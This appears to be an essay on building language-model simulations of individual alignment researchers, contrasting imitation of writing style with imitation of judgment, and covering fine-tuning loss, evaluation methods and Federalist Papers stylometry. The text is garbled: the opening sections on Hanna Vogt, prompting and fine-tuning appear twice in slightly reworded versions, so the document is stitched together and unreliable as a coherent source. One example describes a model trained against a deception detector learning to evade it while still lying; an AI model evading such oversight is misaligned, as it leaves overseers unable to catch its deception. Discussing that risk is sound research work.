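# Imitating a researcher's style and reproducing a researcher's judgment

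## What can be copied from a researcher: manner, conclusions and judgment

A simulated researcher is a language model, a program trained to predict text, set up to answer as one named researcher would. Most of the interest in such models comes from AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, because experienced researchers there are scarce. A model can sound like a researcher without having that person's judgment, meaning how they choose problems, weigh evidence and decide what to try or reject. People who know the researcher's writing can quickly tell whether an imitation sounds right, but judgment is much harder to check.

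Hanna Vogt, an invented researcher, studies deception in language models and has been posting about it for ten years. She puts rough odds on everything, apologises for her small samples, and sooner or later brings up smoke alarms. A younger colleague builds a simulated Vogt from the posts and asks it whether to spend six months training a model against a deception detector, a tool that flags answers in which the model seems to be lying. The simulation answers "maybe 65/35 in favour", apologises for the thin evidence, compares the detector to a smoke alarm and recommends going ahead. Everyone in the group agrees that it sounds just like her. The real Vogt would have turned the project down immediately. She thinks that a model trained against a detector mostly learns to evade it, so the group would end up with a model that still lies and a detector that no longer catches it. She never published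 this view, because the projects she stopped because of it never produced a paper.

A simulated Vogt would be useful because there are few safety researchers, whereas a model can run in as many copies as the budget allows. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) puts the number of people working on technical AI safety at about 600 full-time equivalents, up from about 300 in 2022. *Project MIRI as a Service*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes simulating researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an early alignment organisation. Ideally, one would upload the researchers' minds and run thousands of fast copies. Since nobody can do that, the post suggests collecting everything a person ever wrote, training the best available model on it, and repeating this when a better model comes out. Others have proposed simulating well-known forum writers to comment on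 drafts, though the essayist Gwern warns in *Virtual Comments* that such a model may invent personal experience in the writer's name.

The argument for simulating trusted researchers is that the copies should do about as well as the researchers would, but faster. That depends on the copies judging as the originals do. If the simulated Vogt only writes like her, a colleague who follows its advice is relying on a reputation that Vogt earned with judgment the copy lacks.

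### Style, conclusions, and the reasons behind them

An imitation of a researcher may share her style, which is how she writes apart from what she claims: word choice, sentence rhythm, hedges, favourite comparisons. It may share her conclusions and recommend what she would recommend. It may also share the reasons and priorities that lead her there. An imitation can reach her conclusions for different reasons as easily as it can write in her style and reach different conclusions. Suppose a second simulated Vogt rejects the detector project, as the real Vogt would, but only because six months of training costs too much. If computing gets cheap enough, the copy will approve a project that Vogt still thinks is a mistake.

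In *Can Large Language Models Simulate Human Cognition Beyond Behavioral Imitation?*, Gu, Liu and colleagues (2026) score a simulated scholar's choice of keywords separately from its starting premises, its preferred trade-offs, its patterns of reasoning, and whether it avoids approaches that the real scholar has criticised.

Evidence about style is easy to collect because every page a person writes contains some. In a test for *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026), participants picked which of two replies was more likely written by a given Reddit user. They did this for ten users in about half an hour. Evidence about conclusions requires a record of decisions, which is partly public. *MirrorMind* (2025) draws on the publication lists of 200 scientists. One of its tests gives a model a scientist's recent papers and asks which of ten candidate papers the scientist wrote next.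 A correct answer shows that the model can predict the scientist's choice, but doesn't show why the scientist made it.

Researchers' reasons are recorded less than their manner or conclusions. *Preparing for AI Assisted Alignment Research We Need Data*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that published papers and posts are easy to collect but give little insight into how research proceeds step by step. It proposes capturing the process through document edit histories, recordings of meetings and screens, and researchers talking aloud as they work. The researcher Neel Nanda estimated that narrating his thoughts would make an hour's work take him 10 to 20 percent longer, and the post concedes that many people would find constant recording intrusive. Gu and colleagues instead use the introductions of published papers, which they acknowledge are shaped by peer discussion, revision and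 the conventions of a discipline. In an introduction, authors explain why they took up the project but rarely mention the ones they dropped.

A study of people who buy windows and doors gives an idea of what better evidence would require. In *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) interviewed 293 homeowners for about half an hour each and built a digital twin of each one, a model supplied with one person's data that answers new questions as that person would. They then showed the people and the twins the same advertisements and asked both to explain their responses. Twins built from interviews predicted people's responses better than twins that had only demographic data. The explanations revealed that one cause of the twins' errors was a difference in reasoning. People tended to react quickly and by feel, while the twins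 deliberated, especially about images and videos. However, the explanations were people's own accounts of their reasons, which need not be the real ones, and the decisions were about mailers and commercials. A researcher's sense of which problems are worth two years of work would be much harder to capture in a half-hour interview.

### Personal fidelity and competence

The simulated Vogt gave bad advice by Vogt's own standards, but she could be wrong about detectors, so the advice may still have been good. *Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes competence, which concerns the quality of the work, from personal fidelity, which concerns whose judgment the system represents. In its example, two analysts recommend different forecasts from the same records because they weigh uncertainty differently. Both forecasts may meet professional standards, but a twin of the first analyst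 should produce only the first forecast, and a faithful twin will also repeat its owner's mistakes.

Xu and colleagues therefore want evaluators to score the twin's agreement with the person separately from the quality of its work. The agreement score should come from held-out cases, which are decisions the builders did not use to make the twin, and the person and the twin should have comparable information. They also suggest using as a control a capable assistant that merely knows the person's preferences. If the twin agrees with the person no more often than the assistant does, it has probably not captured her characteristic judgment. A commenter under *Project MIRI as a Service* proposed a simpler test, which is to ask the model and the researcher the same questions, compare their answers, and let the researcher rate the model as a substitute for herself.

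AI agents can already do competent research without copying an individual researcher. In *Automated Alignment Researchers*, Anthropic set nine copies of its model Claude Opus 4.6 to work on an alignment problem, each with a workspace, a forum for sharing findings and a server that scored its ideas. The copies got slightly different starting instructions so that they would not all pursue the same idea, but none stood in for a particular person. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, working in Anthropic's fellows programme, gave similar agents ten alignment failures to reduce, including deception and flattering agreement. The agents' best methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger than the one they had practised on. For comparison, 28 experienced human researchers got up to eight hours to develop their own methods.

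Work on reducing a measurable failure is scored with benchmarks, which are standard tests, so it hardly matters whose judgment the agents have, and someone doing that work may not need a simulated Vogt. Her name matters on questions with no benchmark, such as whether a research direction is worth starting, because people trust an answer to such a question based on the record of the person who gives it. Vogt's record is a reason to trust a copy only to the extent that the copy judges as she does.

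### Prompting, documents and fine-tuning

There are three common ways to build an imitation, and builders often combine them.

Prompting means writing instructions that the model reads before the question. The first proof of concept in *Project MIRI as a Service* is a one-paragraph prompt telling ChatGPT to imagine it is the world's top alignment expert, with a list of beliefs and a habit of saying "I don't know". A prompt adds no knowledge beyond what it states. In *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026), telling models to answer as experts made their answers longer and apparently deeper but less clear and direct, and the gain in depth seemed to come largely from a change in manner. In tests on six models in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026), expert personas helped with some writing and role-play tasks but lowered accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice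 test of knowledge. Both studies used generic experts, so they provide little evidence about prompts that name an individual.

Supplying documents means giving the model the researcher's own texts along with the question, either the whole corpus or passages that a search program selects. The model itself doesn't change, but it can consult the texts when it answers. This seems to be the better way to reproduce a person's opinions accurately. According to *Individual Turing Test* (2026), retrieved memories preserved a person's opinions and past content, while further training mainly captured style.

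That further training is fine-tuning. The builder takes an existing model and continues its training on one author's works, as a group of philosophers did with the writings of Daniel Dennett, and this changes the model's internal numbers, its weights. Training works by prediction. The model reads the text up to some point, gives a probability to every possible next word (strictly a token, a word or a piece of one), and the training procedure adjusts the weights so that the word the author really wrote becomes more probable. The quantity to be made small is the loss:

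loss = −(1/N) × Σ log p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁)

Here N is the number of words and p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁) is the probability that the model gave to word t after seeing the words before it. The loss weights every word equally, whether it belongs to a habitual phrase or states a conclusion. Suppose Vogt writes "I'd put maybe 70% on this, but I expect the project to fail." If fine-tuning raises the probability of four words in her opening hedge from 0.1 to 0.3 each, the sum rises by 4 × log₂ 3, about 6.3 bits, and the loss falls. Raising the probability of "fail" from 0.5 to 0.9 adds only about 0.85 bits to the sum. I made these numbers up, but the imbalance is real enough, because her hedges appear in every post and her view of this project appears at most once.

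## What can be copied from a researcher: manner, conclusions and judgment

A simulated researcher is a language model, a program trained to predict text, that someone has set up to answer as a particular researcher would. Most of the interest in these models comes from AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, because experienced alignment researchers are scarce. A model can copy a researcher's manner without their judgment, meaning how they choose problems, weigh evidence and decide what to try or reject. People who know the researcher's writing can quickly tell whether an imitation sounds right, but it is much harder to tell whether it has the researcher's judgment.

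Hanna Vogt, an invented researcher, studies deception in language models and has posted about it for ten years. She puts rough odds on everything, apologises for her small samples and often mentions smoke alarms. A younger colleague builds a simulated Vogt from the posts and asks it whether to spend six months training a model against a deception detector, a tool that flags answers in which the model seems to be lying. The simulated Vogt recommends going ahead, with odds of "maybe 65/35 in favour", an apology for the thin evidence and a comparison of the detector to a smoke alarm. Everyone in the group agrees that it sounds exactly like her. The real Vogt would have quickly turned the project down. She thinks that a model trained against a detector mostly learns to get past it, so the group would end up with a model that still lies and a detector that no longer catches it. She never published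 this view, because the projects she stopped for this reason never produced a paper.

One reason to simulate a researcher is that there are few of them, while a model can run in as many copies as the budget allows. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that about 600 full-time equivalents work on technical AI safety, up from about 300 in 2022. *Project MIRI as a Service*, a post on the forum LessWrong, sketches a plan to simulate researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an early alignment organisation. Ideally one would upload their minds and run thousands of fast copies. Since nobody can do that, the post proposes collecting everything a person ever wrote, training the best available model on it, and repeating this when a better model comes out. Others would simulate well-known forum writers to comment on drafts, though the essayist Gwern warns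 in *Virtual Comments* that such a model may invent personal experience in the writer's name.

The argument for using copies of trusted researchers is that they should do about as well as the researchers would, only faster. This holds only if the copies judge as the originals do. If the simulated Vogt only writes like her, a colleague who follows its advice is relying on Vogt's reputation without getting her judgment.

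### Style, conclusions, and the reasons behind them

An imitation of a researcher may share her style, which includes word choice, sentence rhythm, hedges and favourite comparisons but not what she claims. It may also share her conclusions, so that it recommends what she would recommend, and it may share the reasons and priorities that lead her there. It can share her conclusions without her reasons as easily as it can share her style without her conclusions. Suppose a second simulated Vogt rejects the detector project, as the real Vogt would, but does so because six months of training costs too much. When computing gets cheaper, the simulation approves a project that the real Vogt still thinks is a mistake.

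Some researchers already score these things separately. In *Can Large Language Models Simulate Human Cognition Beyond Behavioral Imitation?*, Gu, Liu and colleagues (2026) rate a simulated scholar's choice of keywords separately from the premises it starts from, the trade-offs it prefers, its patterns of reasoning, and whether it avoids approaches the real scholar has criticised.

Evidence about style is easy to find because every page a person writes contains some. In *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026), participants picked which of two replies each of ten Reddit users had more likely written. The whole task took about half an hour. Evidence about conclusions requires a record of decisions, part of which is public. *MirrorMind* (2025) uses the publication lists of 200 scientists. In one of its tests, a model is given a scientist's recent papers and must pick which of ten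 candidate papers the scientist wrote next. A correct answer shows that the model can predict a choice, but doesn't explain why the scientist made it.

The reasons behind a researcher's choices are recorded less often than the researcher's manner or conclusions. According to *Preparing for AI Assisted Alignment Research We Need Data*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, published papers and posts are easy to collect but give little insight into the step-by-step process of research. The post proposes recording that process through document edit histories, meetings, screen recordings and researchers talking aloud while they work. The researcher Neel Nanda estimated that narrating his thoughts would make his work take 10 to 20 percent longer, and some people would find constant recording intrusive. Gu and colleagues instead use the introductions of published papers, and they acknowledge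 that peer discussion, revision and the conventions of a discipline shape these texts. Authors also use introductions to explain why they took up a project, and rarely mention the projects they dropped.

A study of homeowners and their windows and doors suggests what better evidence would require. In *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) interviewed 293 homeowners for about half an hour each and built a digital twin of each one, a model that uses a person's data to answer new questions as that person would. They then showed the people and the twins the same advertisements and collected explanations from both. Twins built from interviews predicted people's responses better than twins given only demographic data. One cause of the twins' errors was that they reasoned differently from people, who tended to react quickly and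 by feel, while the twins deliberated, especially about images and videos. Without the explanations, these errors would have looked like plain inaccuracy. However, people's own accounts of their reasons may not be accurate, and the decisions were about mailers and commercials. A researcher's sense of which problems are worth two years of work is much harder to capture in a half-hour interview.

### Personal fidelity and competence

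The simulated Vogt gave bad advice in Vogt's judgment, but she could be wrong about detectors. *Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes competence, which concerns the quality of the work, from personal fidelity, which concerns whose judgment the system represents. In its example, two analysts recommend different forecasts from the same records because they weigh uncertainty differently. Both forecasts may meet professional standards, but a twin of the first analyst should produce only that analyst's forecast, and a faithful twin will also repeat the analyst's mistakes.

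Xu and colleagues therefore want evaluators to score agreement with the person separately from the quality of the work. Evaluators should measure agreement on decisions that the builders did not use to make the twin, and the person and the twin should have comparable information. As a control, they suggest a capable assistant that has been given only the person's preferences. If the twin matches the person's decisions no more often than the assistant does, it has probably not captured her characteristic judgment. A commenter under *Project MIRI as a Service* suggested a simpler test: ask the model and the researcher the same questions, compare the answers, and have the researcher rate the model as a substitute for herself.

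AI agents can already do competent research without imitating any particular researcher. In *Automated Alignment Researchers*, the AI company Anthropic gave nine copies of its model Claude Opus 4.6 an alignment problem to work on, each with a workspace, a forum for sharing findings and a server that scored its ideas. The copies got slightly different starting instructions so that they would not all pursue the same idea, and none of them imitated a particular person. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, of Anthropic's fellows programme, gave similar agents ten alignment failures to reduce, including deception and flattering agreement. The best methods the agents found also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger than the one they had practised on. For comparison, 28 experienced human researchers had up to eight hours to develop their own methods.

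When a benchmark (a standard test with a score) can measure success, it hardly matters whose judgment the agents have. Someone who wants to reduce a measurable failure may not need a simulated Vogt. Vogt's reputation starts to matter on questions with no benchmark, such as whether a research direction is worth starting, because people then trust an answer based on the record of the person who gives it. Her record is evidence about a copy only to the extent that the copy judges as she does.

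### Prompting, documents and fine-tuning

Builders have three common ways to make an imitation, and they often combine them.

Prompting means writing instructions that the model reads before the question. The first proof of concept in *Project MIRI as a Service* is a one-paragraph prompt telling ChatGPT to imagine that it is the world's top expert in alignment, with a list of beliefs and a willingness to say "I don't know". *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) found that telling models to answer as experts made the answers longer and apparently deeper but less clear and direct, and the gain in depth seemed to come largely from a change in manner. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026) tested six models and found that expert personas helped with some writing and role-play tasks but lowered accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. Both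 studies used generic experts, so the results may not apply to prompts that name an individual.

Supplying documents means giving the model the researcher's own texts along with the question, either the whole corpus or passages that a search program selects. The model stays the same but can look things up in those texts. This seems to reproduce a person's opinions more accurately than further training does. In *Individual Turing Test* (2026), stored memories preserved a person's opinions and past content, while further training mainly captured style.

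That further training is fine-tuning. The builder takes an existing model and continues its training on one author's works, as a group of philosophers did with the writings of Daniel Dennett, and this changes the model's internal numbers, its weights. Training works by prediction. The model reads the text up to some point and gives a probability to every possible next word (strictly a token, which is a word or a piece of one). The training procedure then adjusts the weights so that the word the author really wrote becomes more probable. It tries to make one quantity small, the loss:

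loss = −(1/N) × Σ log p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁)

Here N is the number of words and p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁) is the probability that the model gave to word t after seeing the words before it. Every word counts equally, whether it belongs to a pet phrase or states the verdict. Suppose Vogt writes "I'd put maybe 70% on this, but I expect the project to fail." If fine-tuning raises the probability of four words in her opening hedge from 0.1 to 0.3 each, the sum improves by 4 × log₂ 3, about 6.3 bits. Raising the probability of "fail" from 0.5 to 0.9 gains about 0.85 bits. The numbers are invented, but the imbalance is plausible, because her hedges appear in every post and her view of this project appears once, if at all. Training does reward learning how she thinks, since a model that had worked out why Vogt distrusts detectors would predict her next post better than one that had only learned to mention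 smoke alarms. But a model can get much of the reward without learning her reasons.

Even very crude language models can distinguish authors by their phrasing. In *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models*, Stropkay, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a small model from scratch on each of eight novelists, including Austen, Dickens and Twain, and stopped when the loss fell to 3.0. At that level, a model typically gives about a 5 percent probability to the actual next word, so it would be a poor source for Dickens's opinions. Yet for every book left out of training, the model trained on that book's author had the lowest loss. When the researchers blanked out everything except function words (common words such as "upon" and "the" that carry little subject matter), the models still learned author-specific patterns for five of the eight novelists.

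Fine-tuning teaches a model facts less easily than style. In *From Style to Facts*, Zhao, Awasthi and Haghtalab (2025) fine-tuned a model on ten tones of voice, and a second model matched 96.3 percent of the replies to the right tone. After fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles about recent events, the model answered only 11 percent of questions about them correctly. Zhao and colleagues don't attribute this gap to anything special about style, since a tone amounts to a few bits of information while the articles held hundreds of facts, and question-and-answer pairs taught facts much better than articles did. Their models also made poor use of fine-tuned knowledge in reasoning that took several steps. These results are discouraging for anyone who hopes to get a researcher's judgment out of her papers, because papers are articles and their value lies in the reasoning.

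Fine-tuning for style can also lower quality. *Predicting Steering Vectors and Adapter Weights for Few-Shot Author-Style Transfer* (2026) found that a few examples in the prompt failed to convey an author's style in abstracts of scientific papers. Fine-tuning conveyed most of it, but the share of abstracts that were preferred, the main measure of quality, fell from 97.9 to 38.1 percent.

Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Your AI Twin Meet People for You?*, tested whether AI twins that talk more like a person also judge more like that person. They built twins of 710 people from recorded video calls, simulated calls between the twins of 355 pairs, and used those calls to predict how much the real people had liked each other. The predictions correlated at 0.28 with the real ratings. Making the twins talk more like their owners did not improve the predictions in the planned test, and in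 a second, exploratory round the correlation dropped to 0.09. But the methods also damaged the twins' speech, with fine-tuned twins repeating whole sentences in about 70 percent of calls, so a cleaner imitation might do less harm. Even the plain twins correctly identified which partner had liked the other more in only 53 to 54 percent of pairs, where chance is 50 percent.

### Testing an imitation

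An imitation passes an indistinguishability test if judges cannot reliably tell it from the original. In a voice-matching test, which is one version of this, judges decide whether a text sounds like a particular person. Many of these tests use a forced choice, in which the judge must pick from a fixed set of options. The chance rate is the share of right answers that guessing would produce, which is 50 percent with two options, 20 percent with five and 10 percent with ten. A score closer to the chance rate can mean that the imitation is better or that the judges knew less about the person. In a small sample, a high score may be luck, since someone who guesses on ten two-way choices gets seven or more right about 17 percent of the time.

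Human judges cost money, so many researchers instead use a model judge, a language model that scores or compares texts. Model judges are known to favour answers because of their position, their length, or because the same model wrote them. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) adds that a judge that reads only the final text cannot tell a claim that somebody checked against the literature from an unchecked one. This problem matters more for research ideas, because the judge may reward an idea when the text leaves out prior work. In a pilot, the judge took a citation as a sign of low originality. In another study, of simulated patients, model judges rated plain GPT-4 as more faithful than a purpose-built simulation, while human experts rated the simulation as more faithful. Running each comparison in both orders and counting a preference only when the two results agree reduces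 position bias, but it doesn't help the judge identify unchecked claims.

In any test of an imitation, human or model, it helps to ask what the judges had access to and what they used. The same question applies to a scholar judging a disputed essay, an expert examining a doubtful painting, or a reviewer reading a paper that may be made up. The Reddit participants could open a user's earlier posts and were instructed to go by posting history and writing style. Vogt's colleagues had ten years of her posts and could have walked down the corridor to ask her, but they went by the odds and the smoke alarm.

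## The Federalist Papers: identifying an author without reading the argument

Statisticians can often identify an author without considering what the author is arguing. The best-known case is the Federalist Papers, essays that Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay published anonymously in 1787 and 1788 to persuade New Yorkers to ratify the United States Constitution. Of the 77 essays that appeared in newspapers, historians generally give five to Jay, 43 to Hamilton and 14 to Madison, and treat three as joint work by Hamilton and Madison. Either Hamilton or Madison could have written the remaining twelve. Neither man hurried to claim them, probably because each later took political positions that his own essays had opposed. The lists attributed to Hamilton were published only after his death, and Madison published his own a decade later.

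The two men also wrote alike. In 1941 the statistician Frederick Mosteller and a colleague measured sentence lengths in the undisputed essays and found that Hamilton averaged 34.55 words and Madison 34.59. Mosteller and Wallace (1963), in *Inference in an Authorship Problem*, counted individual words instead. They published their full account in 1964 as the book *Inference and Disputed Authorship*.

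### Choosing the words

Mosteller and Wallace wanted words whose rate of use hardly depends on the topic. "War" was unsuitable. Hamilton never used it in 23 of the 48 papers they examined but used it at least 14 times per thousand words in another, presumably because that paper was about war. Function words such as "by", "to" and "upon" come up whatever the subject. Nerbonne (2007), in *The Exact Analysis of Text*, an introduction to a reissue of their book, adds that writers have little conscious control over such common words.

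"Upon" was the best single word for telling Hamilton and Madison apart. Hamilton used it about 3 times per thousand words, and Madison about once in 6,000. "Also" separated them less sharply. Hamilton used it 26 times in 94,000 words (0.28 per thousand), and Madison used it 80 times in 114,000 words (0.70 per thousand). A high rate of "by" usually indicated Madison, and a high rate of "to" indicated Hamilton.

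In a preliminary study, Mosteller and Wallace chose and weighted words using about half of the papers of known authorship, then tested them on the other half. "Upon" separated the authors at least as well on the second half as on the first. Words with more meaning did much worse. For one group of these words, the gap between the two authors shrank from 2.7 standard deviations to 0.9, and for the group that Mosteller and Wallace had trusted least, it shrank from 1.3 to 0.3.

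### Combining the evidence

Most words are weak evidence, so the method adds up many of them. It relies on Bayes' theorem, which in terms of odds is:

final odds = initial odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observed word count if Hamilton wrote the essay, divided by its probability if Madison did. The simplest model for such counts is the Poisson distribution, in which a word expected to occur λ times in an essay occurs x times with probability e^(−λ) λˣ / x!.

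Mosteller and Wallace give an example with rounded rates for "also", 0.25 per thousand words for Hamilton and 0.5 for Madison. In a 2,000-word essay, Hamilton would use the word 0.5 times on average and Madison once. The probability of four uses is 0.00158 for Hamilton and 0.0153 for Madison, so four uses favour Madison by about 10 to 1. A reader with no prior opinion would now favour Madison at those odds, while a reader who started at 999 to 1 for Hamilton would still favour Hamilton at about 100 to 1.

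Suppose the same essay contains no "upon". At the real rates one would expect six from Hamilton and a third of one from Madison. The probability of none at all is e⁻⁶, about 0.0025, for Hamilton and about 0.72 for Madison, which favours Madison by about 290 to 1. If the two words vary independently, the ratios multiply and the essay favours Madison by about 2,800 to 1. It is easier to add logarithms than to multiply ratios. If w is the length of the essay in thousands of words, and μ_H and μ_M are the two authors' rates, a word that occurs x times contributes

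x log(μ_H/μ_M) − w(μ_H − μ_M)

to the log odds for Hamilton. Here "also" contributes −2.3 and "upon" −5.7, and the total of about −7.9 corresponds to 2,800 to 1 for Madison.

The main study used 30 words picked from 165 candidates. Words do not vary independently, and Mosteller and Wallace estimated that correcting for this would reduce the log odds by about 9 percent. A bigger problem was that the Poisson model does not allow a writer's rate for a word to change from one piece to the next, as it can in practice. They therefore repeated the analysis with a more cautious model, the negative binomial. For one of Hamilton's essays, the Poisson log odds were more than double the negative binomial log odds.

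The cautious model identified the right author for all 98 papers of known authorship, but this was a lenient test because the word rates came from those same papers. It also attributed all twelve disputed essays to Madison. After adjustments, the odds in Madison's favor were 80 to 1 for No. 55, the weakest case, 800 to 1 for No. 56, and much higher for the rest. Mosteller and Wallace didn't take the largest figures literally, because they might have made a mistake or Madison might have heavily revised essays that Hamilton drafted. They thought heavy revision unlikely, but some scholars still argue that many of the twelve were joint work.

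The evidence comes from so many words that changing one makes little difference. When Hamilton prepared a book edition of the essays, he added a "whilst", a typical Madison word, to No. 51. Removing it changes the log odds only from −21.9 to −21.2.

### Burrows's Delta

Mosteller and Wallace had two candidates and a lot of text by each. In 2002 John Burrows proposed a simpler measure, Delta, that can compare a text with any number of candidates. According to *Testing Burrows's 'Delta'*, he presented it using the 150 most frequent words in verse by 25 English Restoration poets.

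The first step is to standardise. For each word, take its frequency f in a text, subtract its mean frequency μ across the whole set of texts, and divide by its standard deviation σ:

z = (f − μ) / σ

The z-score gives the number of standard deviations by which the text is above or below the average for that word. Delta is the mean of the absolute differences between the z-scores of two texts D and D′ over n words:

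Delta(D, D′) = (1/n) × Σ |zᵢ(D) − zᵢ(D′)|

A small Delta means the two texts use common words at similar rates. The table gives an example for three words, with invented frequencies per thousand words and z-scores in brackets.

| Word | Mean | Standard deviation | Disputed essay | Author A | Author B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 60 | 8 | 64 (0.5) | 72 (1.5) | 62 (0.25) |
| by | 8 | 2 | 10 (1.0) | 11 (1.5) | 6 (−1.0) |
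| upon | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 (−1.0) | 0.3 (−1.2) | 3.0 (1.5) |

The disputed essay differs from author A by 1.0, 0.5 and 0.2, so Delta is 1.7 / 3, or about 0.57. It differs from author B by 0.25, 2.0 and 2.5, so Delta is 4.75 / 3, or about 1.58, and author A is the better match. Raw frequencies would have favoured author B, with an average difference of 2.8 compared with 3.1 for A. "The" is so common that an ordinary variation in its rate outweighs the large difference in "upon". According to Evert, Proisl and colleagues (2015), in *Towards a better understanding of Burrows's Delta in literary authorship attribution*, Burrows standardised the frequencies to treat all the words "as markers of potentially equal power".

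Evert and colleagues tested Delta and two variants on 75 novels in each of English, French and German, three by each of 25 authors. The best variant measures the angle between two texts' lists of z-scores. It grouped most of the novels correctly by author over a wide range of word-list lengths.

### Same style, opposite thesis

Neither method measures what a text claims. Suppose Hanna Vogt writes a 1,000-word post that ends "I expect the project to fail", and someone changes "fail" to "succeed". If neither word is among the 150 most common, Delta between the two posts is exactly zero. Adding a "not" instead would raise the rate of one of those 150 words by about one per thousand, and Delta would probably stay below 0.01.

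In 1793 Hamilton, writing as Pacificus, defended President Washington's proclamation of neutrality, and Madison argued against him as Helvidius. Mosteller and Wallace included some of these essays to see whether their method worked on a wider range of writing, and it did. Among Madison's essays, the attribution was least certain for the fourth Helvidius, which was slightly more likely to be Hamilton's under some versions of the Poisson model.

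So an excellent Delta match between Vogt and her simulation would show that the simulation uses "the" and "by" as she does, but not how it would judge the detector project.

### Does hedging show how a person weighs evidence?

One objection is that some habits of style are also habits of thought. Vogt may write "maybe 70%" because she is rarely certain, and if so, a copy that never hedged would get both her style and her judgment wrong. One of the 30 words in the Federalist study supports this a little. Hamilton used "probability" more than Madison did, and a writer who mentions it more often may also think about it more.

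The objection is right that a mismatch can be informative. If the simulated Vogt sounds far more certain than the real one, its users should be suspicious. But a match is much weaker evidence, because a word count measures how often someone hedges, not what they hedge about. Two simulations could both write "maybe" four times a page, one about claims Vogt doubts and the other about claims she is sure of. Some hedging is also just politeness, or what reviewers expect.

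Stylometrists also have a reason to avoid hedging words. Mosteller and Wallace found that Hamilton's use of "may" varied too much for the Poisson model, and they warned that auxiliary verbs in general seem to depend dangerously on the topic. If Vogt weighs evidence well, she should hedge more where the evidence is thin, so her rate of "may" should vary a lot from post to post, which would make it less useful for identifying her.

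### How well language models copy individual authors

*Decoding AI Authorship* (Alsadhan, 2026) compared imitations with originals on several such traits, including confidence. The originals were 300 poems each by Walt Whitman and William Wordsworth, and 3,000 tweets each by Donald Trump and Barack Obama. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each wrote the same number of imitations, from a one-sentence prompt that named the writer and a topic and gave no examples.

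A program that scores texts by the kinds of words in them measured how much confidence and status each text conveyed, on a scale up to 100. Trump's tweets had a median of 63. GPT-4o's imitations scored 84, Claude's 51 and Gemini's 61. GPT-4o came very close to Wordsworth on this measure, at 61.2 against 61.5, but scored 81 against his 26 on a measure of personal, self-revealing writing. The similar confidence and status scores don't show that GPT-4o was sure of the same things as Wordsworth.

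Perplexity, another form of the loss from the previous section, was the most useful measure for telling imitations from originals. It is roughly the number of equally likely words a language model would be choosing among at each point in the text, so predictable writing has a low perplexity. Obama's tweets had a median of 64, and the imitations were between 18 and 28. The poems were harder to tell apart this way. Claude's Whitman poems had a median of 83, against 82 for the real ones, but they varied much less in perplexity. The middle half of Claude's poems covered a range of 23 points, against 49 for Whitman's.

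Alsadhan then trained classifiers to separate human from machine writing. A classifier that used only eight measures, including perplexity, was about as accurate as a neural network that used the full text. However, the models that wrote the machine texts date from 2024 and had no samples to copy, so the result is little evidence of what a determined imitator could do.

Samples help in some kinds of writing. Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025), in *Catch Me If You Can?*, gave language models a few texts by each of more than 400 ordinary people and collected over 40,000 imitations per model. They tested whether a program attributed the text to the right person, whether it judged two texts to be by the same person, how closely measurable features of style matched, and whether a detector flagged the text as machine-written. The models came fairly close to people's style in news articles and emails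 but struggled with blogs and forum posts. Alignment researchers publish much of their thinking in forum posts, so a simulated Vogt would have to write in a form the models found harder to imitate.

In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, Gupta and Ishihara (2026) tested how well six models available in January 2026 could imitate 100 Amazon reviewers. They picked these reviewers from 2,144 because their reviews were the most consistent in style. A model read three of a reviewer's reviews, each about 700 words, and wrote a new one about a different kind of product. Some prompts gave minimal instructions, while others gave detailed advice on style and told the model not to copy. Each model produced 400 reviews.

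To score the imitations, Gupta and Ishihara used a program that turns each text into a list of numbers, so that texts by the same person tend to be close together. Two human reviews by the same person were on average 0.20 apart, and two by different people 0.37. The best dividing line was 0.265, so an imitation counted as a success if it was closer than that to the reviewer's real texts. Gemini 3 Pro succeeded 32.5 percent of the time, Claude Opus 4.5 2.5 percent and Grok 4.1 Fast 1.5 percent. GPT 5.2, GPT 5.2 Pro and DeepSeek 3.2 never succeeded. The reviewers were all unusually consistent, but five of the six models still found the more consistent ones easier to imitate, so success rates for ordinary reviewers would probably be lower.

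Gemini's lead was mostly due to copying. With the minimal prompt, its reviews contained 743 sentences that exactly matched a sentence in the reviews it had read, whereas there were 58 such matches between the reviewers' own texts. Telling it not to copy only reduced this to 690. One reviewer had complained that "Convincing fitbit to implement it is the hard part", and Gemini reused the sentence with "the developers" in place of "fitbit". It also copied "happy with this purchase I would buy this again", which the reviewer had written about one product, and used it as the verdict on another, in a category it had seen no review of. This raised its score for sounding like the reviewer, but it is hardly evidence that the reviewer would have liked the second product. Similarly, in a simulation of 217 AI researchers covered in a later section, word overlap with the real researchers rose while judgment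 scores fell.

### Why readers and classifiers disagree

Readers often accept imitations that a classifier would identify, and in some later tests they preferred the machine's version. Gupta and Ishihara cite two studies in which readers failed to detect imitations of individual authors. Their own classifiers used word counts to identify the source of each review, either a human or one of the six models. They were right about 87 percent of the time, compared with about 14 percent for guessing, and recognised more than 95 percent of the human reviews.

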